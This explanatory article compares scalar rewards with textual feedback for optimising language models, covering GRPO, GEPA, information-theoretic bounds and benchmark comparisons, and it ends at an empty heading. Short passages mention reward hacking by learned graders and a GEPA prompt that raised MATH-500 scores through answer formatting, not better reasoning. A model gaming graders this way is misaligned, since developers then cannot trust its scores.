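# Textual feedback and scalar reward in optimising language models, and the limit set by the base model

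## What are scalar reward, textual feedback, prompt optimisation and weight updates?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After its initial training, developers can improve it at a particular task by letting it attempt the task, evaluating the attempts, and then changing either the network's internal parameters or only the instructions it reads. The evaluation may be a number, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or text, such as an error message. Work on these options falls partly under reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its own actions, and partly under prompt optimisation, the automatic search for better instructions.

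Suppose a model answers a programming problem by writing a function named separateSquares, and the function crashes during testing. A training system that records only success and failure stores a reward of 0. The test environment also produced an error message. The message, printed in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), reports a ZeroDivisionError at line 73 of separateSquares, with the triples (26, 30, 2) and (11, 23, 1) as the last input before the crash. A programmer who saw only the 0 would have to reread the whole solution. With the message, they could go to line 73, look at the divisor, and rerun that input to find out how it became zero, though they would still have to work out the repair themselves.

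One complete attempt like this, with all the model's reasoning and tool calls, is a *rollout*. Rollouts take time and money, so researchers often compare methods by how many they need. Each rollout leaves a text record, its *trace*. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) separates the *execution trace*, the record of what the model wrote and did, from the *evaluation trace*, the text that the environment produces while computing the score. In the example, the code of line 73 belongs to the execution trace and the ZeroDivisionError to the evaluation trace.

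A *scalar reward* is a single number given to a rollout as a grade. In mathematics and coding it usually comes from an automatic checker that compares final answers or runs tests, but it can also come from a separately trained reward model. *Textual feedback* is text about a rollout that a learner can read, such as a compiler error, a failed test, a critique by another language model or a human grader's explanation. The text can include the score. For example, a message that three out of ten tests failed gives the grade and some of the reasons for it.

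Optimisation starts from a *base model*, which here means any saved version of the network, including one already trained to follow instructions. Its *weights* are the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. Qwen3-8B, an open model that both Hübotter's and Agrawal's groups used, has about eight billion of them. A *weight update* changes those numbers. The *prompt* is text that the model reads before it answers, and *prompt optimisation* rewrites this text without changing the weights. In one reasoning task from *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024), the starting prompt told the model to think step by step and end with the answer in a fixed format. The optimised prompt also told it to list each item with its quantity and add up the list, and accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. *TextGrad* distinguishes this from *instance optimisation*, which revises one answer to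 one problem, such as a program that only has to pass its own tests. An optimised prompt has to help on questions that weren't used to write it.

### How GRPO turns scores into a weight update

Much of the evidence on scalar reward comes from one algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call it the workhorse of current training on tasks with checkable answers. A score means little by itself, since a 1 on a question the model always gets right is no news. GRPO therefore has the model attempt the same question several times and compares the attempts with one another:

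1. The model produces a group of rollouts on one question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64; groups of 8 or 16 are now conventional. Take 8.
2. A checker scores each rollout. Say 2 succeed and 6 fail, which gives two 1s and six 0s.
3. The trainer computes the mean score, 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores spread around the mean. For k successes among G rollouts with scores of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. Here that is √12/8, or 0.433.
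4. Each rollout gets an *advantage*: its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. A success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and a failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.
5. The trainer gives every token in a rollout that rollout's advantage, then adjusts the weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable.

The last step is crude because, if the crashing function came from such a group, its correct lines would get the same −0.58 as the division that caused the crash. Working out which parts of a rollout led to its success or failure is the problem of *credit assignment*. GRPO handles it only by averaging over many rollouts, so that tokens that appear mostly in failures become less likely. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a version in which a reward model scores every reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum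 of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. This did better than a single score at the end, but it needs a reward model that can grade steps reliably, and the trainer still receives only numbers.

A different failure occurs when all the rollouts in a group get the same score. If all 8 fail, every score equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. (The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula is undefined, but in practice the update is zero.) The same happens when all 8 succeed, though the missed update matters less then. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. If the model solves a question with probability p, a group of G rollouts is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a question the model solves one time in twenty, a group of 8 is silent about 66% of the time. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with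 recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of silent groups at 44% for groups of 8.

This problem affects hard questions most, and those are often the ones a developer most wants the model to learn. A model that fails eight times in different ways may get eight different error messages, but GRPO uses none of them.

Two well-known variants of GRPO change the arithmetic, but neither they nor GRPO can learn from a group in which every rollout fails. Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the example become +0.75 and −0.25. DAPO discards groups whose rollouts all get the same score and samples more questions to fill the batch. Bay and Yearick prove that, with scores of 0 or 1, the size of an ordinary GRPO update is proportional to the group's standard deviation, for a given contrast between its correct and incorrect rollouts. The update is therefore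 largest when half the rollouts are correct.

### Which signal, and where the lesson goes

GRPO learns from a score and stores what it learns in the model's weights. These are separate choices, and a method can make either one without the other. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, a blog post on learning from text, describes weight updates as one place where learning can accumulate and text that the model reads as another.

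Scores can guide changes to a prompt. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave a language model a few sample questions and a list of earlier prompts, each with its accuracy on training questions, and asked it to write a prompt that would score higher. They then tested the new prompts and added them to the list. This method, OPRO, does not explain why a prompt did badly, so the optimising model has to guess from the scores. Even so, one search on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, found the instruction "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". Google's PaLM 2-L scored 80.2% with that instruction, against 71.8% with "Let's think step by step".

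Textual feedback can also be used to change either the prompt or the weights. In GEPA (Agrawal and colleagues), a *reflection model* reads traces and feedback from a few rollouts and rewrites the prompt. In SDPO (Hübotter and colleagues), the model re-evaluates its own attempt with the feedback in its context, and training moves the weights towards those revised judgements so that the model can later do without the feedback.

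| | Lesson stored in the context, weights frozen | Lesson stored in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from a score | OPRO | GRPO |
| Learns from text | GEPA | SDPO |

The best-known comparison in this area is between GEPA and GRPO, which are in diagonally opposite cells of the table. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average over six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. This result is useful for anyone choosing between the two methods, but it is much weaker evidence about textual feedback, because GEPA both uses text instead of a score and changes the prompt instead of the weights. GEPA might need fewer rollouts because an error message is more useful than a score of 0, or because a capable model can act on a new paragraph of instructions immediately, while weight updates change a model in small steps. Agrawal and colleagues themselves describe the two methods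 as working in different parameter spaces.

An experimenter has to hold the storage fixed to measure what the signal contributes, for example by comparing SDPO with GRPO or GEPA with OPRO, and hold the signal fixed to measure what the storage contributes. The second comparison is more complicated because a frozen model can do only what its weights already allow when given the right text. The best score it can reach this way is its *context ceiling*, and a method may look good simply because the starting prompt scored far below that ceiling.

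Even comparisons along one row or column are imperfect, since the named methods also differ in how they search and how much computing they use. A cleaner design changes one thing within a single system. *Learning on the Job* (2026) does this with an agent that keeps its weights fixed and writes lessons into a memory after each task. In one condition, the agent reflects on the conversation and a pass-or-fail verdict. In the other, it also gets the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Both conditions use the same storage, so a difference in results would point to the signal, although a full correction gives more information than an error message.

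A developer can use both prompt optimisation and weight updates. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) alternates between them, using GEPA to revise a set of prompts (the "fast weights") and reinforcement learning to update the model's parameters (the "slow weights").

### Origins of learning from text

The methods that learn from text go back to several papers from 2023. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent wrote a short reflection after each failed trial and read it before the next one, usually keeping no more than three. The agent reached 91% on HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. In some experiments the environment returned only pass or fail and the model wrote its own explanation from its trace, so the line between a score and text is less sharp than the table suggests. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023)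 used no outside evaluator. One model drafted an answer, criticised it and revised it. This worked well for dialogue and for making code readable, but hardly at all for mathematics, where GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. The models could not reliably tell whether a solution contained an error, and ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an external source indicated whether the answer was wrong, the gain rose above 5%, which suggests that the models lacked information that more of their own criticism would not have supplied.

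Both of those methods worked on the problem at hand, whereas ProTeGi uses criticism to improve a reusable prompt. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. ProTeGi runs the prompt on a batch of examples, shows a language model some of the errors, asks what is wrong with the prompt, and asks for an edit that fixes it. They called the criticism a "gradient", after the quantity that gives the direction in which to change each weight in ordinary training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues extended the idea to systems made of several model calls, where criticism of the final output leads to criticism of the step before it, and so on back to the prompt. In the same month, Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan (2024), in *Trace is the Next AutoDiff*, gave the optimising model the program's execution trace along with feedback, including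 error messages, arguing that a single scalar observation gives no direction for improvement. The word "gradient" is still used, though Yuksekgonul and colleagues offered it as a metaphor and *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) rejects it in its title. Unlike a numerical gradient, which is derived from the function by calculus, a written criticism is a language model's guess about what went wrong, so ProTeGi tests its edited prompts on data before keeping any of them.

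## How much can a model learn from a score, and how much from a written explanation?

When the function separateSquares crashed, one test run produced both a reward of 0 and an error message. Information theory lets us compare the two by measuring, in *bits*, how much each reduces the receiver's uncertainty. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. A message the receiver could have predicted carries almost no information.

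### Bits per rollout

Suppose a model solves a question with probability p and gets a reward of 1 or 0. On average that reward carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at p = 0.1 and about 0.08 bits at p = 0.01. At p = 0.01 about four fifths of the total comes from the rare successes. A success carries 6.6 bits but happens once in a hundred rollouts, and each failure carries about 0.015 bits. A group of 8 rollouts on such a question fails entirely with probability 0.99^8, or about 92%. GRPO then makes no update, so it doesn't collect even the little that the failures carry.

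A score provides fewer bits per token when the rollout is long. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that training on long reasoning chains yields less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, and training on long agent tasks perhaps less than 1 bit per million. It estimates about 3 bits per token for late pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. These figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either source.

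John Schulman derives the ceiling for reinforcement learning in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025. The derivation covers policy-gradient methods, the family to which GRPO belongs. Such a method builds each update from two ingredients: the direction in which to move the weights to make the rollout more probable, and the rollout's advantage. The direction depends only on the model and on what it did. Given the training history, it therefore reveals nothing about the unknown reward function R, and everything the update conveys about R has to come through the advantage:

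I(update; R | history) ≤ H(advantage)

Here, the mutual information I is the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. If the advantage can take B different values, its entropy H is at most log₂ B, regardless of the model's size or the rollout's length.

Schulman's experiments fit this calculation. One run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, or 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Its smallest version, with about 3 million parameters on Llama-3.1-8B, learned as well from rewards as training all the weights did. In supervised training on larger datasets, small LoRA versions ran out of capacity and fell behind. This doesn't prove that the bound explains why so few parameters were enough for learning from rewards, since those tasks might need only a small change to the weights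 anyway. Schulman notes that the limit may apply only to policy gradients. An algorithm that trains the model to predict what it will observe could extract more information from the same episode.

### Why the text behind a score carries at least as much

Consider an evaluator that runs ten tests, prints the result of each and then counts the passes. Anyone with the printout can work out the count, but nobody can reconstruct the printout from the count. The *data-processing inequality* is the general form of this observation. If an evaluator computes a score R from an evaluation trace E, then for any quantity θ that the learner wants to know,

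I(θ; R) ≤ I(θ; E).

The two sides of the inequality are equal only if the score preserves everything in the trace that bears on θ. A count of three failures in ten tests fits 120 different lists of failed tests, so the list can carry up to 6.9 bits more than the count. The inequality applies only when the score is derived from the text. If someone grades an essay and then adds a hurried comment, the comment may omit most of what determined the grade and be less informative than the grade.

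The same reasoning exposes an error in *bits per sample*, a blog post that compares reinforcement learning with supervised learning. When a model produces the correct one-token answer with probability p, the post puts the information from seeing that answer at −log₂ p and the information from a pass-or-fail reward at H(p). At p = 0.01, these are 6.6 bits and 0.08 bits. The two are equal at p = 0.5, and the post concludes that the reward is more informative above that point. But a learner who sees the correct answer also knows whether its own guess was right, so on average the answer can't give it less information than the reward does. The error comes from comparing −log₂ p, the surprise of one particular answer, with H(p), an average over success and failure.

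Longer feedback is not necessarily more useful. A failed test run can print thousands of lines of memory addresses and timestamps. These are hard to predict, so they contain many bits, but hardly any of those bits concern what to change in the program. The learner must also be able to interpret the feedback. An encrypted error message contains as much information as the plain one, because the inequality assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) draws the same distinction between delivered and usable information. A model too weak to connect "line 73" with the divisor on that line learns no more from the ZeroDivisionError than from the score of 0.

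### Counting attempts in a small search problem

Suppose a program has four settings with ten possible values each, and it works only if all four are right. There are 10,000 combinations. A learner starts with no idea which is correct and never repeats a combination it has ruled out. The number of attempts it needs depends on what it receives after each failure:

| Feedback after a failed attempt | Expected attempts, including the successful one |
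|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 5,000.5 |
| The number of settings that are right | under 20 |
| The position of the first wrong setting | 19 |
| The positions of all wrong settings | 8.5 |
| The first wrong setting and its correct value | 4.6 |
| All four correct values | 2 |

If the learner is told only that an attempt is wrong, it works through the list and finds the answer halfway down on average. If it is also told the position of the first wrong setting, each failure rules out one value of that setting. It tries an average of 4.5 wrong values for each of the four settings, so it fails 18 times on average before it succeeds. If it is told all the wrong positions, it can search the four settings at the same time, and needs only as many attempts as the setting that takes longest to get right.

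For L settings with S values each, the expected number of attempts is (S^L + 1)/2 if each attempt is marked only right or wrong, and L(S − 1)/2 + 1 if the position of the first error is also given. With ten values per setting, doubling the number of settings from four to eight raises the expected number of attempts to about 50 million without the position and 37 with it.

The useful message, the position of the first error, is very short. On the first attempt it carries 0.52 bits on average, because the first error is by far most likely to be in the first setting. The verdict alone carries 0.0015 bits, about 350 times less.

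A score usually works better on real tasks than on this one. A language model already knows something when it starts, and if it solves a question half the time, it needs only two attempts on average to find a correct answer without an explanation. Real explanations are also less reliable than these, and fixing one part of a program can break another.

### Formal results on learning from language feedback

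*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this pattern. In its setting, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and reads feedback. Each action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. The agent's *regret* is the total reward it loses compared with always taking the best action.

The agent considers *hypotheses*, which are text descriptions of how the task works, one of them true. The theory makes three assumptions:

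- The agent can work out from a hypothesis what reward each action would earn.
- It has a verifier that checks whether a hypothesis is consistent with the feedback received so far. The verifier doesn't have to know whether the hypothesis is true.
- The feedback is unbiased, meaning that the hypothesis that generated it fits it at least as well, on average, as any other.

Xu and colleagues measure difficulty by the *transfer eluder dimension*. In a sequence of actions, an action counts as new if two hypotheses can both fit the feedback on all the earlier actions, within a tolerance, and still predict different rewards for it. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is new. When it is small, feedback on a few actions determines the rewards of all the others.

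The main example is a hidden solution of L reasoning steps, each chosen from S possibilities, with a reward of 1 only if every step is right. If the agent learns only whether the whole solution is correct, the dimension is of order S^L. It falls to order S·L if the agent learns the index of the first wrong step, to order L if it also gets the correction, and to a constant if it sees the full solution. Feedback on the first wrong step has an advantage over the reward that is exponential in L, because it lets the agent work out the steps one at a time, while the reward depends on all of them at once.

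Xu and colleagues also prove that, by this measure, text is no harder to learn from than reward if the verifier can use the text to distinguish any two hypotheses that predict different rewards. Feedback that fails this condition may be worthless, and the dimension is infinite for random text.

These results give upper bounds, so a problem with a large dimension isn't always hard. The regret bound for the paper's algorithm, HELiX, grows with the square root of the dimension. But if the feedback gives the best action and no information about rewards, the dimension can be infinite even though HELiX solves the problem in one step. In experiments on Battleship and Minesweeper, HELiX earned more reward than the same language model reasoning in the ordinary way. Both agents read the feedback, so this result supports HELiX's way of exploring but doesn't compare text with scores.

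*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025), the paper behind Stanford AI Lab's post, gives a second theoretical argument. It treats each text as a point in a d-dimensional space, with one dimension for each independent way the text could vary. If every critique leads to an edit that, on average, moves in a direction that improves the text, the error remaining after N edits is at most (1 − α)^N of the original error, for some α that doesn't depend on d. For methods that use only scores or preferences, the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with d, according to the paper.

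The argument depends mostly on the assumption that critiques point towards improvement, and Lee and colleagues themselves call the model highly idealised. Their claim about scores is also too broad. It applies to a search that samples candidates at random and keeps the best, but their example is a quadratic function, which can be worked out completely from (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 exact scores at well-chosen points. For d = 100 that is 5,151 evaluations, which is a lot but far fewer than an exponential search would need.

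### Could more scores do the same job?

The table of settings already suggests an objection to the case for text. A plain count of correct settings involves no language, yet it cuts the search from 5,000 attempts to under 20. To use it, the learner changes one setting at a time. The count rises if the new value is right, falls if the old value was right, and otherwise stays the same.

Additional numerical rewards can exponentially reduce the number of samples a learner needs. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, construct a two-step problem whose reward depends on d features. A learner that sees only the total reward needs a number of samples exponential in d. With a reward after each step, about d²/ε² samples are enough to get within ε of the best policy.

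How much step-by-step rewards help seems to depend on the data. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that a learner can often recover step rewards from totals by regression. The error grows only polynomially with the number of steps, provided that the data cover the situations and actions that the improved policy will visit. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) analyses processes where meeting this condition becomes exponentially harder as the process gets longer, and the final outcome carries exponentially less information about a step the further back it lies. In a manufacturing example with 10,000 final test results, outcomes are enough to evaluate steps up to about 47 stages from the end if each stage preserves 85% of the signal, and 72 if it preserves 90%. Running more rollouts from the same starting point helps only a little. If their outcomes have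 correlation ρ, any number of them gives at most as much information as 1/ρ independent rollouts, which is four when ρ is 0.25.

Grading the steps also worked better in experiments on mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), reward models trained on step labels beat those trained on outcomes at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. A larger reward model supplied the step labels in that comparison.

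Stanford AI Lab replies in a footnote that a number at every step still doesn't show what went wrong or how to fix it, and that dense rewards are hard to design and easy to exploit. The theory of Xu and colleagues partly supports the first claim. A list of step scores can supply the location of the first error, which is enough to go from S^L to S·L, but going from S·L to L takes the correction, which ordinary step scores don't contain. That second gain is modest with ten values per setting, but a correction could save far more in code or proofs, where each line or step has an enormous number of alternatives. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns that learned step graders can be biased, miscalibrated and open to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task well. A language model that writes critiques is a learned grader too, so the same warning applies to it.

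Another standard remedy is a *value function*, which estimates, partway through a rollout, the chance that it will succeed, so a trainer can see where that chance dropped. But fitting one to past scores adds no new information about the task. Emadi points out that in language-model training these estimates tend to become nearly constant for early steps, and argues that under the model's assumptions this is the best estimate from the available data.

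Stanford AI Lab makes the stronger claim, in a second footnote, that reinforcement learning needs exponentially more samples than imitation even when value functions are perfectly representable. It cites *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019). That paper proves exponential lower bounds on the number of samples when a linear function approximates the value function, and when one represents the best policy perfectly. It lists the case of a perfectly linear optimal value function as an open problem, so the footnote's claim goes beyond what the paper proves. The comparison with imitation also concerns demonstrations of correct behaviour, which contain much more information than most critiques.

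### Few bits, but about the right thing

Rewards also have an advantage that bit counts don't measure. If a reward correctly measures what the developer wants, the average policy-gradient update points towards more of it. This holds exactly only for simpler policy-gradient methods than GRPO, which changes how much weight each question gets by dividing by the standard deviation. Individual updates are noisy, but more rollouts reduce the noise. If a critic repeatedly attributes an error to the wrong line, collecting more of its critiques doesn't help.

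*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that describes itself as speculative, defends scalar rewards. It points out that reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in ten training steps, while training the model to imitate its own successful rollouts works less well, even though imitation provides a signal at every token. The post argues that most tokens have little to do with success, so the denser signal is mostly noise for the task, whereas the single bit of reward is entirely about the task. It adds that more computing can overcome variance but not bias.

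This is a good reason not to rank training signals by their number of bits. It is a weaker argument against textual feedback, because the comparison is with next-token prediction, and an error message about the failing line is as directly about the task as the score is. The post also includes the caveat that a few bits are enough only when the base model is already close to solving the task.

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on answers it had revised after reading a critique. A mathematical correction keeps the resulting gradient unbiased for the model's first attempts, but makes it very noisy. Dropping the correction gave more stable training and better final results, so in these experiments the bias did less harm than the variance. But rewards still determined whether each revised answer became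 more or less probable, so the result doesn't show that a model can safely learn from critiques alone.

Without such a check, a learner in the search problem that trusted every message could rule out a correct value and never find the combination, whereas the slow search with "wrong" always finds it. If each message independently had a 10% chance of being false, a run of 18 messages would be free of errors only 15% of the time.

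A model can reduce the harm from wrong feedback by testing it before relying on it. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) applies this approach to the constraints a model infers from feedback. On a film recommendation task, the method succeeded 73% of the time within 20 evaluated outputs, compared with at most 42% for the prompting methods in the comparison. When the experimenters deliberately corrupted the inferred constraints, the method also held up better than accumulating them all, as long as it could reliably detect the false ones. In programming, rerunning the tests is one way to detect them.

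## How does an optimiser turn textual feedback into a better prompt?

A prompt optimiser that learns from critiques has to allow for wrong ones. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) therefore uses a language model to read the feedback and propose an edit to a prompt, but uses only scores to decide whether to keep the edit. "Genetic" refers to deriving new prompts from a pool of earlier ones, and "Pareto" to the rule for choosing which prompt in the pool to revise next.

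GEPA works on systems that call a language model several times, with a separate prompt for each call. Each call is a *module*. Agrawal and colleagues used one such system to answer questions from HotpotQA, where every question needs facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The system searches with the question, summarises what it finds, writes a second search query, searches again, and answers. When the answer is wrong, any of these steps may be at fault.

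### One iteration of GEPA

The developer supplies the system with simple starting prompts, some training examples, a separate *selection set* for comparing prompts, and a *feedback function*. The feedback function scores a rollout as usual but also returns text. On HotpotQA the text lists the relevant articles that the system has not yet retrieved. One iteration goes as follows:

1. GEPA picks a parent from its pool of candidates. A candidate is a full set of prompts, one for each module.
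2. It picks one module to revise, taking the modules in turn. Say it is the one that writes the second query.
3. It runs the parent on a minibatch of three training questions and records the traces. The feedback function returns a score and some text for each rollout.
4. The reflection model reads the module's current prompt together with the traces, scores and feedback, and writes a new prompt. Its instructions ask it to include facts specific to the task and any general strategy that the rollouts used.
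5. GEPA runs the revised system on the same three questions. If the average score has not risen, it throws the revision away.
6. If the score has risen, GEPA adds the revised system to the pool and runs it on every example in the selection set.

When the rollout budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

Retesting on the same three questions takes few rollouts, but it's a weak test. The reflection model's feedback named the articles missing for those questions, so a prompt that merely listed their titles could pass. The selection set guards against this because its contents are never shown to the reflection model, but it also uses most of the rollouts. HotpotQA's selection set has 300 questions, so a rejected edit uses 6 rollouts and an accepted one uses 306. With Qwen3-8B, GEPA called the reflection model 64 times on this task, which accounts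 for about 384 minibatch rollouts out of 6,871 in total. Nearly all the rest were used to score candidates and gave the reflection model no textual feedback.

DSPy, a framework for building systems out of language-model calls, includes an implementation of GEPA in which feedback text is optional. If the developer's function returns only a number, the reflection model receives a sentence stating the score, plus the trace, and must infer what went wrong. The DSPy documentation recommends a strong reflection model such as GPT-5. Agrawal and colleagues used a harder test in their main experiments, where each model rewrote its own prompts.

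### Choosing which prompt to revise

An optimiser could always revise the prompt with the best average so far. The trouble is that it may then spend its whole budget on small variations of one idea. GEPA instead looks at the score on each task separately. Suppose the pool holds three prompts and the selection set has four tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
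| Prompt A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Prompt B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Prompt C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

GEPA first finds the prompts that reach the best score on each task. These are B on tasks 1 and 3, A and B on task 2, and C on task 4. It then removes any prompt that another one *dominates*, meaning that the other does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. B dominates A, so A drops out. C stays, although its average is the same as A's, because nothing else solves task 4. B now leads on three tasks and C on one, so GEPA picks B as the next parent with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. An optimiser that followed the average would pick B every time and might never find out what C does differently on task 4. (C may also just have been lucky there, in which case GEPA wastes some effort on it.)

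Agrawal and colleagues tested whether GEPA's Pareto selection matters by replacing it with two simpler rules on four benchmarks with Qwen3-8B. The average score rose by 12.44 points with Pareto selection, by 6.05 when GEPA always revised the best prompt, and by 5.11 when it kept a pool of the best four prompts, as ProTeGi does.

Later work makes the rule look less important. In *GEPA-Curator*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026), including Agrawal, found little difference between GEPA with and without Pareto selection, so they dropped it. Their experiments used minibatches of 16 tasks and much stronger reflection models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. Better-informed edits may lead to fewer dead ends, though nobody has tested that explanation directly. In *Simplicity is Enough*, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) replaced the search with a single agent that revises a single lineage of prompts.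 In each round, the agent examines up to 15 of the worst failures and works out which module caused them, whereas GEPA takes the modules in turn. It matched or beat GEPA on most of six benchmarks, using between a seventh and a half as many rollouts.

### What a learned prompt contains

The starting prompt for HotpotQA's second query was one line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." After optimisation for GPT-4.1 Mini, the prompt filled most of a page. It now includes the context that the system has already searched with the original question, along with instructions to target articles the first search missed and to avoid paraphrasing the question. It also describes a common pattern in which the first search finds articles about only one of the entities involved, while the missing article covers something connected or broader. For example, if the summary gives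 the population of a small parish and the question is about the whole region, the query should be something like "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

Any developer of the system already had some of this information. The starting prompt did not mention the earlier search, so part of the improvement reflects how little that prompt contained. But a person would have had to read a number of failures to notice the point about connected entities.

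A learned prompt can also improve a score without improving the reasoning. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) ran GEPA with a DeepSeek model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8%. A hand-written prompt gained 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant. GEPA's prompt told the model to give only the final boxed answer after its reasoning, to use exact values instead of decimals, and to write multiple-choice answers in the format of the answer key. With these rules, answers that had nearly matched the key matched it exactly. GEPA's gain is useful if software will check the answers, but it probably doesn't mean the model got better at mathematics.

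### GEPA and GRPO on six tasks

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six benchmarks, using Qwen3-8B for every module. Besides HotpotQA, these were:

- HoVer, where the system must find all the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim.
- IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys exact constraints, such as using a word at least three times. The constraints in the test set do not appear in training.
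- PUPA, where a trusted model gets help from an untrusted one and must not pass on the user's personal information.
- AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math, two sets of mathematics problems.

GRPO trained for 500 steps. Each step used 4 questions with 12 rollouts per question, which makes 24,000 rollouts. GEPA's budget was much smaller and varied by task, because Agrawal and colleagues matched it to that of MIPROv2, an older optimiser that uses scores to choose instructions and worked examples. These are the scores on held-out test questions:

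| | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

MIPROv2 averaged 47.84, a little below GRPO.

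GEPA's lead of about 6 points comes almost entirely from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks its lead averages 0.65 points, and on LiveBench-Math it is less than one question in a test set of about 123. In the first version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues covered four tasks and reported an average lead of 10% in the abstract. Adding the two mathematics benchmarks reduced the lead to 6 percentage points in the version published at ICLR 2026.

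HotpotQA and HoVer are also the tasks with the most informative feedback. On both, the text lists the articles the system should have found, which is close to giving the reflection model the correct answer. On PUPA, the text only splits the score into response quality and leaked information. We would expect this pattern if more informative feedback helps the optimiser more. But GRPO never received the article names, and both retrieval systems may have had unusually large room to improve, since the HotpotQA module started with a one-line prompt that left out most of its task. The results are consistent with all three explanations.

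GRPO beat GEPA by 6 points on AIME-2025. The test has 30 problems with five attempts at each, so the gap is 9 answers out of 150, and its size is uncertain. Yet GEPA had matched GRPO's best validation score on all six tasks, including AIME. The AIME prompt was chosen from a large pool using only 45 validation questions, so part of its validation score may be due to luck.

### Was the GRPO baseline strong enough?

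After 24,000 rollouts, GRPO had gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench. Reinforcement learning may struggle with these systems, or the training may not have worked very well.

GRPO used LoRA in the main experiment instead of training all the weights, but this is probably not the main reason it trailed GEPA. Even a very small LoRA was enough in the Thinking Machines experiments. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GRPO with all the weights trainable, though only on a version of HoVer with two searches, and GEPA led by a similar margin.

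GRPO's tuning is harder to judge. Agrawal and colleagues tried several values by hand for the learning rate, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the limit on the size of each update. They also write that the trainer accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update, but it is unclear what counts as a step. If they mean 20 of the 500 training steps, GRPO changed the weights only 25 times, which would make the run a poor test of the method. If they mean 20 single rollouts, there were about 1,200 updates.

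GRPO's budget of 24,000 rollouts was also at the low end, as Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects used up to hundreds of thousands. Training recipes have changed since then. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, which combines GEPA with reinforcement learning, uses GRPO with a different loss and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The six-task experiment is good evidence that GEPA does more with a few thousand rollouts on an 8-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't show how well GRPO would have done with more training or better settings.

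### GPT-4.1 Mini and later checks

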